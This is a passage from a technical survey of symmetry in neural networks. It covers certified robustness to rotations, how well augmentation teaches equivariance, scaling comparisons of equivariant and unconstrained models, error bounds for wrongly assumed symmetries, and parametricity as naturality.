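*Certification* proves that a network classifies a particular image correctly under every transformation in a continuous range, such as all rotations up to 30° in either direction. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast certification method called Super-DeepG.

As an image turns, each pixel's brightness follows a curve. The method computes the brightness at a few angles and fits one straight line below these points and another above them. The curve could still cross a line between the points, so the method also uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change. Suppose the range of angles is 1°, or about 0.0175 radians, and the gap between the curve and a line changes by at most 29 units per radian. If the method splits the range into 250 equal parts and computes the gap at the middle of each, the gap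 elsewhere can differ from the nearest computed value by at most 29 × 0.0175/500, or about 0.001. The method then moves the lines outwards to allow for this difference, which guarantees that they enclose the curve at every angle in the range.

A verifier then carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections:

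| Images | Network | Rotation range | Correct without rotation | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2 convolutional and 2 linear layers | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 convolutional and 2 linear layers | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet | pre-trained network from a 2024 verification competition | ±5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 |

An image can fail certification even if the network classifies it correctly at every angle, because the bounds may be too loose. With the same network, the researchers could certify only 86% of the images when they divided the MNIST range into intervals of 6° instead of 1°. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduced bounds made of several line segments, which follow the curve more closely. These bounds certified 91% of the images with 6° intervals,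 but took much longer.

Certified rates are lower still for camera movements, which change perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended certification to cameras viewing flat scenes. They certified 76% of MNIST images for sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5° and none for turns of up to 10°. For a traffic-sign network, they certified no images under any of six kinds of movement of up to 5° or one metre, though many of these checks ran out of time. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images under shifts of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°.

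These guarantees depend on how the software fills in parts of the scene outside the original image. For rotations of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when the borders were filled with black and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels. A certificate covers only the image tested, so a certified rate for a whole collection is an estimate from a sample.

Methods that reach larger networks give weaker guarantees. *Randomized smoothing* classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and combines the answers. *TSS* (2020) used it to certify 30.4% of images under rotation on the large collection ImageNet. The certificate applies to the combined classifier instead of the original network, and it holds only with high probability, because the method estimates the combined answer from a sample. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder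 Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) searches for the worst transformation while estimating how fast the output can change, and applies this method to large ImageNet networks and to networks that classify video. But the search could in theory miss the worst transformation and wrongly report that the network is robust.

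## How well do networks learn a symmetry from data?

When developers don't build a symmetry into a network's architecture, they rely on the network to learn it in training, usually through data augmentation. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, works this way, although AlphaFold 2 had built-in equivariance. Such networks range from almost exactly symmetric to not symmetric at all, depending heavily on which transformations the training data contain.

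### Why augmentation gives no guarantee

For many networks, transforming the input has the same effect on the output as changing the weights in a corresponding way. For example, swapping the two inputs of 3a + b gives the same result as swapping the weights 3 and 1. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) shows that, for such networks, a loss averaged over all transformations is the same for any set of weights and its transformed version. The loss surface is therefore symmetric, and weights that make every layer equivariant lie on its axis of symmetry. On the axis, the loss does not slope towards either side, so training that starts there generally stays there.

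Training normally starts off the axis, however, and may not move towards it. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares augmentation with restricting the layers to equivariant ones. Under certain conditions on the architecture, the slope of the loss is zero at the same points on the axis for both methods. But a point that is stable for the restricted network can be unstable under augmentation, because the loss may fall in directions that lead away from the axis.

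A model with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose f(x) = wx + w²x² should return 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. It is invariant under a change of sign only if w = 0. Its two predictions are w² + w and w² − w, so its average squared error is

w⁴ − w² + 1.

This loss is symmetric in w and has zero slope at w = 0, where it has a local maximum of 1. Training from any other starting point ends at w = 0.71 or w = −0.71, where the loss is 0.75. With w = 0.71 the model predicts 1.21 for x = 1 and −0.21 for x = −1, so full augmentation has produced an asymmetric model. Larger networks can usually be both accurate and nearly symmetric, but augmentation still does not guarantee exact symmetry.

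Averaging over many training runs can restore the symmetry. If the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the runs end at 0.71 and half at −0.71, and their average prediction is 0.5 for both inputs. Earlier researchers had proved more generally that the average over all random starting points is exactly equivariant, even though a single trained network is not. Dong and colleagues extend this result to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights in a single training run. Under certain conditions, a distribution that starts symmetric stays symmetric, so its average prediction is equivariant. In practice, one averages over a finite number T of sampled networks, which adds an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

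### Fast learning in three molecular tasks

Shen and colleagues followed three unconstrained models through training and measured how much of the loss on held-out data came from asymmetry. EScAIP is a transformer that passes information between neighbouring atoms and predicts the forces on the atoms of small molecules. Proteína, described earlier, is a transformer that turns noise into protein structures. VoxMol is a three-dimensional convolutional network that removes noise from molecules stored as densities on a grid.

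| Model | Training examples | Asymmetry's share of the loss after 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | 950,000 | 0.1% | up to 0.3% for a time, then 0.006% at the end |
| Proteína | 225,000 | at most 2% | after a million steps, 0.04% at stage 0, about 6% at stage 0.9 and 3% at stage 0.99 |
| VoxMol | 1.1 million | about 2%, down from 80% | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

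The early fall took about the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set. It came 4% of the way through the first pass with all the protein data, and after about 53 passes with 0.1% of the data, or about 200 proteins. This makes sense if the model learns the symmetry mainly from the random rotations, since every step provides new ones even when the molecules repeat.

When EScAIP trained on 500 or 5,000 molecules, its equivariance error fell at first and then kept rising, whereas with more data it decreased in the long run. Shen and colleagues suspect a kind of overfitting. By contrast, VoxMol's equivariance error grew only as a share of its loss, because the rest of the loss fell faster.

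Shen and colleagues explain the fast start by the shape of the loss surface. Its *condition number* is the ratio of its strongest to its weakest curvature, and a high value slows gradient descent. For example, if a bowl curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, each step small enough to be stable in the steep direction covers less than 2% of the remaining distance in the shallow one. After 500 training steps, the equivariance error had a lower condition number than the error of the group-averaged prediction, by a factor of about 1,000 in EScAIP, 100 in Proteína and 10 in VoxMol. Its surface also looked smoother. These measurements support the explanation but don't prove it, because they covered only some of each model's weights (from 1,500 to 33,000).

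EScAIP's architecture may also explain why it ended up so much more symmetric than Proteína and VoxMol. It describes each molecule by features that do not change under rotation, and only its last step can break the symmetry. That step multiplies the x, y and z components of the arrows between atoms by numbers computed from three separate lists of weights. If the three lists are equal, the model is exactly equivariant. Shen and colleagues prove that, with the other weights fixed, the equivariance error grows as the square of the lists' deviation from their mean. During training the error and the deviation rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The architecture does not explain the speed of the early fall in error, which was just as fast in the other two models.

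### Ratios of errors and shares of loss

Domina and colleagues report figures that look much worse. They trained PET on MAD-1.5, a varied collection of molecules and materials, for 2,000 passes through the data. For each test structure, they divided the equivariance error by the prediction's absolute error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

These percentages are median ratios of errors, while Shen and colleagues report shares of a squared error, so the two are not directly comparable. Squaring the ratios gives about 1%, 10% and 7%, but these are still medians over structures, not shares of the total. Suppose a model has total errors of 1, 1 and 10 on three structures, and an equivariance error of 0.3 on each. The median ratio is 30%, or 9% after squaring. But the squared equivariance errors add up to 0.27 and the squared total errors to 102, so asymmetry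 accounts for only 0.3% of the loss. The published figures therefore do not show that PET is less symmetric than EScAIP.

PET learned its symmetries abruptly. For about the first 20 training passes, its outputs consisted mostly of a component that does not change under rotation, even for forces, which should turn with the molecule. This component then dropped sharply in the force predictions, and the vector component became dominant. At the same point, the orientation-dependent errors in the energy fell almost to zero. The degree-2 component of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

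Because of this late start, the output-layer repair described earlier could still halve an equivariance error for stress. The layer is linear, so Domina and colleagues could calculate its best weights directly after one pass over a grid of rotations of each training structure. The repair improved the symmetry of most other outputs only slightly, which suggests that ordinary augmentation had already trained the final layer well.

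Domina and colleagues also examined PoLAr-MAE, a model that labels points along particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Rotating the whole event changed the labels of a few points, mainly in fine structures where the labels were already unreliable. In their models, large equivariance errors tended to accompany large prediction errors.

Augmentation does not always bring a network so close to symmetry. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) tested small networks that predict two numbers describing how molecules in a liquid crystal line up. For a group of eight rotations, augmentation reduced the equivariance error from 0.079 to 0.059 for one number and from 0.087 to 0.061 for the other. For a group of four, one of the two errors did not improve. The errors with augmentation were roughly 10,000 times those of networks with built-in equivariance.

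### Symmetries that the data show only in part

Without augmentation, a network can learn a symmetry only from the variety already in its data and from its architecture. In *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (Amarel, Miller and colleagues, 2026), these were enough for one symmetry but not for another. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer as emulators, which replace a slower simulation by predicting a fluid's next state. Both learned to treat shifted flows alike, with a median relative error of about 1% or less, although the data's starting states were not equally likely in every position.

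By contrast, the networks handled only some rotations and reflections accurately. A square has eight symmetries, and the laws of fluid flow are unchanged under all of them. But the collection of starting states used for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous fluids, was symmetric under only four: doing nothing, a half turn, and reflections in the two diagonals. Both networks were accurate under these four. Under quarter turns and reflections from left to right or top to bottom, their squared error rose nearly 10,000-fold. An ordinary test would have missed this, because both networks were accurate on flows in their original orientation.

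To find out why, Amarel and colleagues measured whether a training step on one flow also reduced the loss on a transformed copy. It did for the four learned symmetries, but for the other four the effect was close to zero, so the networks in effect treated the transformed flows as unrelated problems. The effects were similar for both sets at first and diverged early in training. These measurements show which symmetries lack the effect and when the difference appears, but not what causes it, since the one-sided data could explain both the missing effect and the large errors. The architecture probably helped with shifts, because convolution applies the same weights at every position but not in every orientation.

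McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, varied the data while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained convolutional networks to add fine detail to coarse pictures of a turbulent flow between two walls, and tested them on the 24 rotations of a cube, which map the grid exactly onto itself. Eddies point in many directions in the middle of the channel, but their directions vary much less near a wall. Without augmentation, the equivariance error was 0.0034 for a network trained on the middle and 0.017 for one trained near the wall. Augmentation lowered these errors to 0.0020 and 0.0055, so it helped most where the data contained the fewest orientations. More training data also reduced the error, with or without augmentation.

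A network would be more useful still if it could learn a symmetry from some kinds of object and apply it to others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles. The training images showed nine of the digits at every angle and the tenth at every angle except upright. A network that had learned the general rule "rotation does not change the digit" would recognize the upright tenth digit. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did far worse on those images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help, but using more angles did.

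The explanation uses the theory of extremely wide networks, in which a trained network in effect predicts from how similar a new example is to the training examples. An upright 5 is easy to recognize if 5s turned slightly to the left and right resemble it more than other digits do. These rotated 5s are close enough to the upright one only when the training set includes many angles. The network does not learn a general rule for rotation from the other nine digits. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, but it matched the behaviour of the ordinary networks in these experiments.

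Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, had more success with a small transformer that takes the coordinates of points on an object as input. They augmented every class with only small transformations, then tested it on larger ones. The transformer's invariance to rotation, scaling and shifts carried over to the larger transformations, though shifts were the hardest for all the architectures they compared. The accuracy of Deep Sets, which adds up a learned function of each point, fell almost to chance on large shifts.

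The transformer's operations suit these symmetries. Its attention layers use products of the points' features to set how much each point influences another, and the dot product of two vectors stays the same when both rotate. To handle shifts, the trained model often concentrated its attention on a single point, whose position it could subtract from the others to cancel the shift. Dot products are less useful for stretching and shearing, which change angles. The model needed many more augmented copies to learn invariance to them, and even then it was less accurate and less invariant. Combinations of rotations, shifts and scaling were also harder to learn than each one separately. A good result for one group is therefore little evidence about another, even in the same model with the same amount of augmentation.

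### What raises equivariance in image models

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert studied the layers inside image classifiers. For each feature map of a transformed image, they searched for the best match among the transformed feature maps of the original image. This accounts for rotations that move a feature from one map to another, which Kvinge and colleagues had left out when testing conventional networks.

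Training on randomly cropped images made the middle and later layers of a convolutional network more equivariant to shifts, as did RandAugment, which applies a random mix of standard image changes. Mirroring the images had no clear effect. Narrower networks were more equivariant than wider ones, even though the measure is biased toward wider networks, which have more feature maps to choose from and so a better chance of a good match. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network has to use its features more economically.

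Rotating the training images had less effect on the inner layers. The researchers trained networks on upright digits, on digits rotated by random multiples of 90°, and on rotated digits where the network also had to identify the orientation. Rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers was about the same across the three networks, which differed only near the output. Kvinge and colleagues' similar finding on rotated digits therefore cannot be due only to their assumption that features stay in the same map.

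Bruintjes and colleagues also found that convolutional networks were more equivariant than vision transformers in their early and middle layers. Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between the two families, but they measured the error at the output, so the two results are compatible. In Bruintjes and colleagues' study, the transformer was less equivariant to rotation than the convolutional networks in its internal layers, but the most equivariant of all the models after its features were averaged over the image. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant under shifts, but this comparison included only six models, which also differed in many other ways.

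Later measurements found a larger effect of augmentation inside the network. *SEIS* (2026) used a new score to compare ResNet-18 classifiers trained with and without random affine transformations, such as rotation, scaling and shearing. In the deeper layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. The study also tested a network that labels every pixel of an image, which must restore objects' positions after compressing the image. In one of the early layers that restore these positions, augmentation raised equivariance from about 0.44 to 0.63. Invariance stayed fairly low there, as expected when the output has to move with the input.

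## When is it better to build a symmetry in?

Built-in equivariance removes all error from asymmetry, but it restricts the operations a network may use, which can make training slow. Shen and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison between the *loss penalty*, the part of an unconstrained model's loss that comes from asymmetry, and the *efficiency gap*, an equivariant model's disadvantage in speed and ease of training. For rotations in three dimensions, equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because programmers have spent less time speeding up their code. They can also be harder to optimize, so that each training step reduces the loss by less. If the goal is the lowest loss on new data after a fixed number of GPU-hours, the equivariant model is the better choice when the loss penalty is larger than the efficiency gap.

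The slowness comes largely from tensor products, which consist of many small operations, whereas graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large dense matrices. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that equivariant networks have fewer standard recipes for initialization and training, and that developers' time is often scarcer than computing time. Symmetry is not the only reason for the heavy computation, however. *MatRIS* (2026) also attributes the computation required by equivariant *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them, to large numbers of parameters and long training. One such model needed 600 passes through its training data.

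Some symmetries can be built in with almost no loss of efficiency. A transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set if the designer leaves out information about their order. For outputs that should not change under rotation, such as energies, a network can work with distances and angles, which take little computation. Most of the debate is therefore about outputs that must rotate with the input, such as forces and atom positions.

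### AlphaFold 3's change of design

AlphaFold 3 made the question prominent. AlphaFold 2 computed atom positions in a *structure module* that was equivariant under rotations and shifts, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. AlphaFold 3 replaced it with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). The new module works on raw coordinates and has no equivariant layers.

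The developers had already noticed that removing most of the structure module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly. The module also gave each amino acid its own coordinate frame and a set of rotation angles, which was awkward for a system that now had to handle DNA, drugs and ions as well. Diffusion made some parts of that module unnecessary, because the network learns how neighbouring atoms fit together by removing a little noise and learns the overall shape by removing a lot. The developers also found that the architecture did not need equivariance, so they left it out to keep the system simple.

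AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than strong specialized methods in all but one category of prediction, so high accuracy is possible without built-in rotation equivariance. But its developers also changed several other large parts of the system, so the result doesn't show how much equivariance would have helped or hurt.

### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, made a more direct comparison. They simulated solid objects that fall and collide. A network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where every corner point will be at the next. The task is symmetric under rotations, reflections and shifts, as long as the direction of gravity is one of the inputs and turns with the scene. The researchers trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one with a similar structure, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic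 operations per model. With plentiful data, the lowest achievable loss L followed a power law in the number of operations C:

- standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The exponents agree within their uncertainty, so the models differ mainly by a constant factor. The equivariant model's loss was roughly half the standard model's at every budget tested.

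The standard transformer would need about 2^(1/0.268), or 13, times as many operations to halve its loss. The equivariant transformer's advantage may be much smaller in practice, because it used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. Whether it would also outperform the standard transformer given the same number of GPU-hours depends on how well programmers can optimize it.

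In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. When examples were scarce, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant model without augmentation, but matched it with augmentation and thousands of passes through the data. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model did better. Built-in symmetry therefore helped even with plentiful data, contrary to the common intuition that it matters only when data are scarce, although the evidence comes from one task and two models.

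### Scaling exponents for molecules

If two models' losses fall with the same exponent, their ratio stays constant as compute grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found different exponents, so the ratio grows. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples of molecules and a single pass through the data. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they describe geometry differently:

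- The unconstrained network uses the coordinates of the arrows between atoms as ordinary numbers.
- MC-EGNN has equivariant features that are arrows (degree 1).
- GemNet-OC uses only invariant numbers (degree 0), but these include angles that involve up to four atoms.
- eSEN has equivariant features of degrees up to 4.

The table gives the fitted exponents. The third column is calculated from the second and shows how much a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss.

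| Network | Compute exponent | Reduction in loss | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconstrained | 0.142 | 28% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MC-EGNN | 0.173 | 33% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 44% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The last two columns come from a separate fit, which provides a check on the first. It models the loss as AN^(−α) + BD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and compute is proportional to N × D. The best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and data keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, and the loss then falls with compute with exponent αβ/(α + β). For eSEN this gives 0.82 × 0.75/1.57 = 0.39, close to the 0.403 fitted directly.

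According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. eSEN's curve is also steeper than GemNet-OC's, but GemNet-OC has the lower loss until about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured compute in GPU-hours on identical hardware. The curves again became steeper from the unconstrained network to eSEN, so the slower operations did not cancel the benefit. The large difference between those two networks also held on a more varied dataset that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

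A symmetry penalty did not have the same effect. The researchers trained the unconstrained network with a penalty like that of Elhag and colleagues, using five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, and the compute exponent stayed the same. Each step processed six versions of each molecule instead of one, so the loss was almost 30% higher at equal compute (6^0.142 = 1.29). They tested only one form of penalty at scale because training with another, based on tiny rotations, was unstable.

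### Why a nearly symmetric model can still fall behind

These results seem to conflict with the small equivariance errors in the previous section, where asymmetry often caused 2% of the loss or less. If building in the symmetry only removed this 2%, a 15% slowdown would cancel the gain, since it would raise the loss by 2% at the unconstrained network's exponent of 0.142 (1.15^0.142 = 1.02). A tenfold slowdown would raise the loss by 39%. Equivariant networks would then lose almost every comparison based on training time, but they won in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments.

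The conflict disappears if the architecture also improves the group-averaged prediction, which accounts for the rest of the loss. The equivariance error does not measure how good that average is. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh provide some evidence that the architecture does improve it. They averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over random rotations, which removes most of its asymmetry. The loss barely improved, the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations, and the exponent for model size did not change. Most of the network's disadvantage must therefore come from a worse group-averaged prediction.

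We can still only infer that equivariant architecture causes a better average, because Shen and colleagues did not train equivariant counterparts of their models, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that differ in more than symmetry. As a possible mechanism, Brehmer and colleagues suggest that training narrows down a set of candidate functions, and that an equivariant model may need fewer steps to reach a good one because it starts with a smaller set.

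Other differences between the networks could also explain much of the result. GemNet-OC had a better exponent than MC-EGNN even though its features have a lower degree, perhaps because its messages combine information from four atoms instead of two. It also used a wider neighbourhood around each atom. Raising the highest degree in eSEN from 2 to 4 improved the exponent, but both versions are exactly equivariant, so the extra benefit must come from richer geometric features rather than from equivariance itself. The unconstrained network also had only five layers, because adding more made it worse, while MC-EGNN and eSEN had twelve.

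The unconstrained network was also simple, and better designs may do much better. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports large models without built-in rotation equivariance that match leading equivariant potentials in accuracy and speed. They needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, which largely offset the extra passes. They could also match equivariant models on practical tasks, sometimes after small changes to the evaluation procedure.

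Energy conservation, another physical constraint, was harder to give up. In nature, the forces on atoms are the slopes of an energy, so moving atoms around a closed path neither creates nor destroys energy. Some models predict forces directly, which is faster but does not guarantee this property. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* found that such models often did worse in applications than models with the constraint, even when their test errors were equal or lower. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh predicted forces directly in all their networks, so their scaling curves may not apply to simulations.

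### Changing the symmetry within one architecture

In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) reduced the confounding by building one architecture with adjustable constraints, Rapidash, which processes sets of points in space. One version is equivariant under rotations and shifts and keeps track of directions. A simpler version has the same symmetry but uses only distances. A third is equivariant under shifts alone.

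On small molecules, the average error in predicting the strength of the dipole moment was 10.4 thousandths of a unit for the directional version, 17.4 for the distance-only version and 22.1 for the shift-only version. The directional version took about ten times as long per pass, but training the shift-only version for longer did not make it as accurate. The directional and distance-only versions are both exactly symmetric, so the difference between their errors again shows that the kind of equivariant layer matters.

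Many tasks have a preferred orientation, and a rotation-equivariant model cannot normally use it. Vadgama and colleagues compared two ways to provide this information. *Symmetry breaking*, in their terminology, adds a reference frame z, a set of arrows that show how the object is oriented. The network remains equivariant when the object and the arrows turn together:

f(gx, gz) = ρ(g)f(x, z).

Brehmer and colleagues used the same technique when they supplied the direction of gravity. *Equivariance breaking* instead gives the network coordinates as ordinary numbers that do not transform, so equivariance is no longer guaranteed.

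The table compares these options on two tasks. The first is labeling the parts of objects, scored by overlap with the correct labels (higher is better). The second is predicting human movement from only 200 training examples, scored by squared error (lower is better). The rotated inputs were unlike those in training.

| Version | Parts, usual orientation | Parts, rotated | Movement, usual orientation | Movement, rotated |
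|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation-equivariant, directional | 84.27 | 84.17 | 5.43 | 5.42 |
| the same, with a reference frame | 85.44 | 85.39 | 5.73 | 5.73 |
| the same, with coordinates as plain numbers | 85.34 | 36.65 | 5.37 | 46.69 |
| shift-equivariant only | 85.20 | 31.58 | 5.56 | 52.68 |

In the usual orientation, the four versions differ by little more than a point on the first task. Under rotation, the two versions without rotation equivariance fail badly, while the reference frame improves part labelling and keeps the guarantee. Vadgama and colleagues conclude that reference frames consistently help, although in their movement results the frame reduced the error in three of four comparisons and increased it in the one shown here. The user also has to know the correct frame for each object.

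Breaking equivariance was more useful for generating shapes that should all face the same way. A simple test for telling generated shapes from real ones was right 65.8% of the time for the shift-only version, and 62.3% once that version was given plain coordinates. A score of 50% would mean that the test could not tell them apart. A guarantee about rotated inputs has little value here, since the model should never produce a rotated shape.

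Developers can also relax a symmetry temporarily. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) describes a method that adds a symmetry-breaking signal during training and gradually reduces it to zero, and applies it to networks including Rapidash. The signal is meant to make training easier, and the finished network is exactly equivariant.

### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

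The drawbacks so far affect training, and more compute or better code can reduce them. But building in a symmetry that contradicts the task causes errors that training cannot remove. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant under half-turns must give a 6 and an upside-down 6 the same label, so it cannot tell 6s from 9s.

Invariance under half-turns is not wrong for every digit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify each pair of an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g:

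- The equivariance is *correct* if gx also occurs in the data and the right answer changes as the model assumes. A 0 turned upside down is still a 0.
- It is *incorrect* if gx occurs but the right answer changes differently, as with a 6.
- It is *extrinsic* if gx never occurs. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so the data contain no right answer for it.

An invariant classifier has to choose one label for each orbit. Its best choice is the label with the highest total probability in that orbit, and it gets all the other inputs in the orbit wrong. Wang and colleagues call the probability of those other inputs the *total dissent* of the orbit:

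k(orbit) = minimum over labels y of the total probability of inputs in the orbit whose correct label is not y.

The classifier's error rate is at least the sum of k over all orbits (an integral for continuous data). A sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach this bound.

In one of their examples, four inputs form two orbits. The two inputs in the first orbit have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing the label of the more common input is best and leaves a dissent of 0.3. The inputs in the second orbit share a label, so their dissent is zero. Every invariant classifier is therefore wrong at least 30% of the time. For digits, suppose that 6s make up 12% of the images and 9s make up 8%, and that turning any 6 upside down gives a 9 that is two-thirds as common. The best invariant classifier labels all the 6s and 9s as 6, so it is wrong on the 9s, which are 8% of the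 images.

Wang and colleagues also prove bounds for predicting numbers, which depend on how much the correct answer varies within an orbit. Suppose the correct answer for a list (a, b, c) is 3a + b + c, and the lists (1, 4, 2) and (4, 1, 2) are equally common. The answers are 9 and 15. A model that is invariant under reordering does best by predicting 12 for both, which gives a squared error of 9, the variance of the two answers.

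These bounds do not cover extrinsic equivariance, whose effects are harder to predict. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that it could help, but the 2023 paper proves that it can also do harm. A developer therefore cannot assume that a symmetry is safe to build in just because the data never contradict it.

Augmentation with the wrong transformations creates a similar conflict, since it teaches the model that an upside-down 6 is still a 6. But a developer can choose the transformations separately for each class, for example by rotating 0s and 8s but not 6s and 9s, whereas built-in invariance applies to every input. The soft methods described earlier avoid the conflict by letting the network give up part of the symmetry. Another solution is to add a reference frame, like the line under the 6 and the 9 on billiard balls. If the classifier also receives an arrow that shows which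 way is up, it can tell 6 from 9 and still give the same answer when the image and the arrow rotate together.

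## What takes the place of a symmetry when inputs differ in type?

Many components should behave alike on different kinds of input, but the maps between kinds are usually irreversible, so symmetry groups do not cover them. For example, replacing each word in a list with its length gives a list of numbers, but "cat" and "dog" both become 3, so the numbers do not determine the words. Similarly, one can copy a small graph into a larger one, but there is no reversible map between their nodes. Computer scientists faced the same problem in programming languages and found a condition that does not require inverses.

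### Functions that work alike for every type

A programmer can write one function that reverses a list of numbers, words or anything else. Such a function is *parametrically polymorphic*, meaning it follows the same procedure for every type of entry. The course notes *Parametricity* contrast this with *ad hoc polymorphism*, where behaviour can vary with the type. A program that reverses lists of numbers but sorts lists of words is ad hoc.

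In 1983 John Reynolds proved that parametrically polymorphic functions turn related inputs into related outputs. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, used this result to derive equations for a function from its type alone, without looking at its code. Suppose r turns a list of any type into a list of the same type, and a is any function from one type to another. Write map(a) for applying a to each entry. Then, for every list x,

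map(a)(r(x)) = r(map(a)(x)).

In one of Wadler's examples, r reverses a list and a replaces each letter with its numerical code. Reversing (a, b, c) and then converting the letters gives (99, 98, 97), and so does converting first and then reversing. The two results agree because r has to work for every type, so it cannot use any operation that depends on what the entries are. It can only move, drop or copy them.

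Sorting numbers breaks the equation, because it compares entries. Sorting (2, 1) gives (1, 2), and negating each entry then gives (−1, −2). Negating first gives (−2, −1), which sorting leaves unchanged. Doubling commutes with sorting, because it preserves order. Wadler treats the comparison rule as a second input to the sorting function, and the equation then holds whenever a preserves comparisons. Negation reverses the order, so sorting after negation should put the largest entry first. That turns (−2, −1) into (−1, −2), and the two results agree.

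This kind of uniformity is separate from symmetry under reordering. Sorting is invariant under reordering but does not commute with every function applied entry by entry. Keeping only the first entry commutes with every such function but is not invariant under reordering.

The equation also means that one test per list length is enough. Every list of three entries comes from (1, 2, 3) by applying the function that sends 1 to the first entry, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. If r turns (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 1), it must reverse every list of three entries, whatever their type. *Example-Based Reasoning about the Realizability of Polymorphic Programs* (2024) cites a more general result by Bernardy and colleagues (2010), who showed how to test properties of polymorphic functions on a single type.

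Neural networks lack this guarantee because they calculate with the values of their entries. With a = 2 and b = 1, the reordering-equivariant layer from earlier commutes with doubling every entry but not with adding 1 to every entry. It turns (1, 4, 2) into (9, 15, 11). Adding 1 to each output gives (10, 16, 12), but adding 1 to each input first gives (14, 20, 16).

### The commuting square

Category theory provides the general condition. A *category* consists of objects and maps between them. If one map ends where another begins, the two combine into a single map, and every object has a map to itself that changes nothing. In the list example, the objects are types and the maps are functions between types.

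A *functor* from one category to another assigns each object in the first an object in the second, and each map in the first a map in the second, in a way that preserves combinations. "List of" is a functor that turns the type "word" into the type "list of words" and the function a into map(a). For example, taking each word's length and then doubling it gives the same list whether you do it in one pass or two.

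A *natural transformation* from a functor F to a functor G is a family of functions, one for each object. The function α_A for object A takes F(A) to G(A), and for every map a from A to B the family must satisfy

α_B(F(a)(x)) = G(a)(α_A(x)).

This is the exact form of *naturality*, the condition mentioned in the first section. One can draw it as a square with F(A) and F(B) at the top and G(A) and G(B) below them. One route from F(A) to G(B) goes across and then down, and the other goes down and then across. The square *commutes* if both routes always give the same result. For list reversal, F and G are both "list of", and α_A reverses lists with entries of type A.

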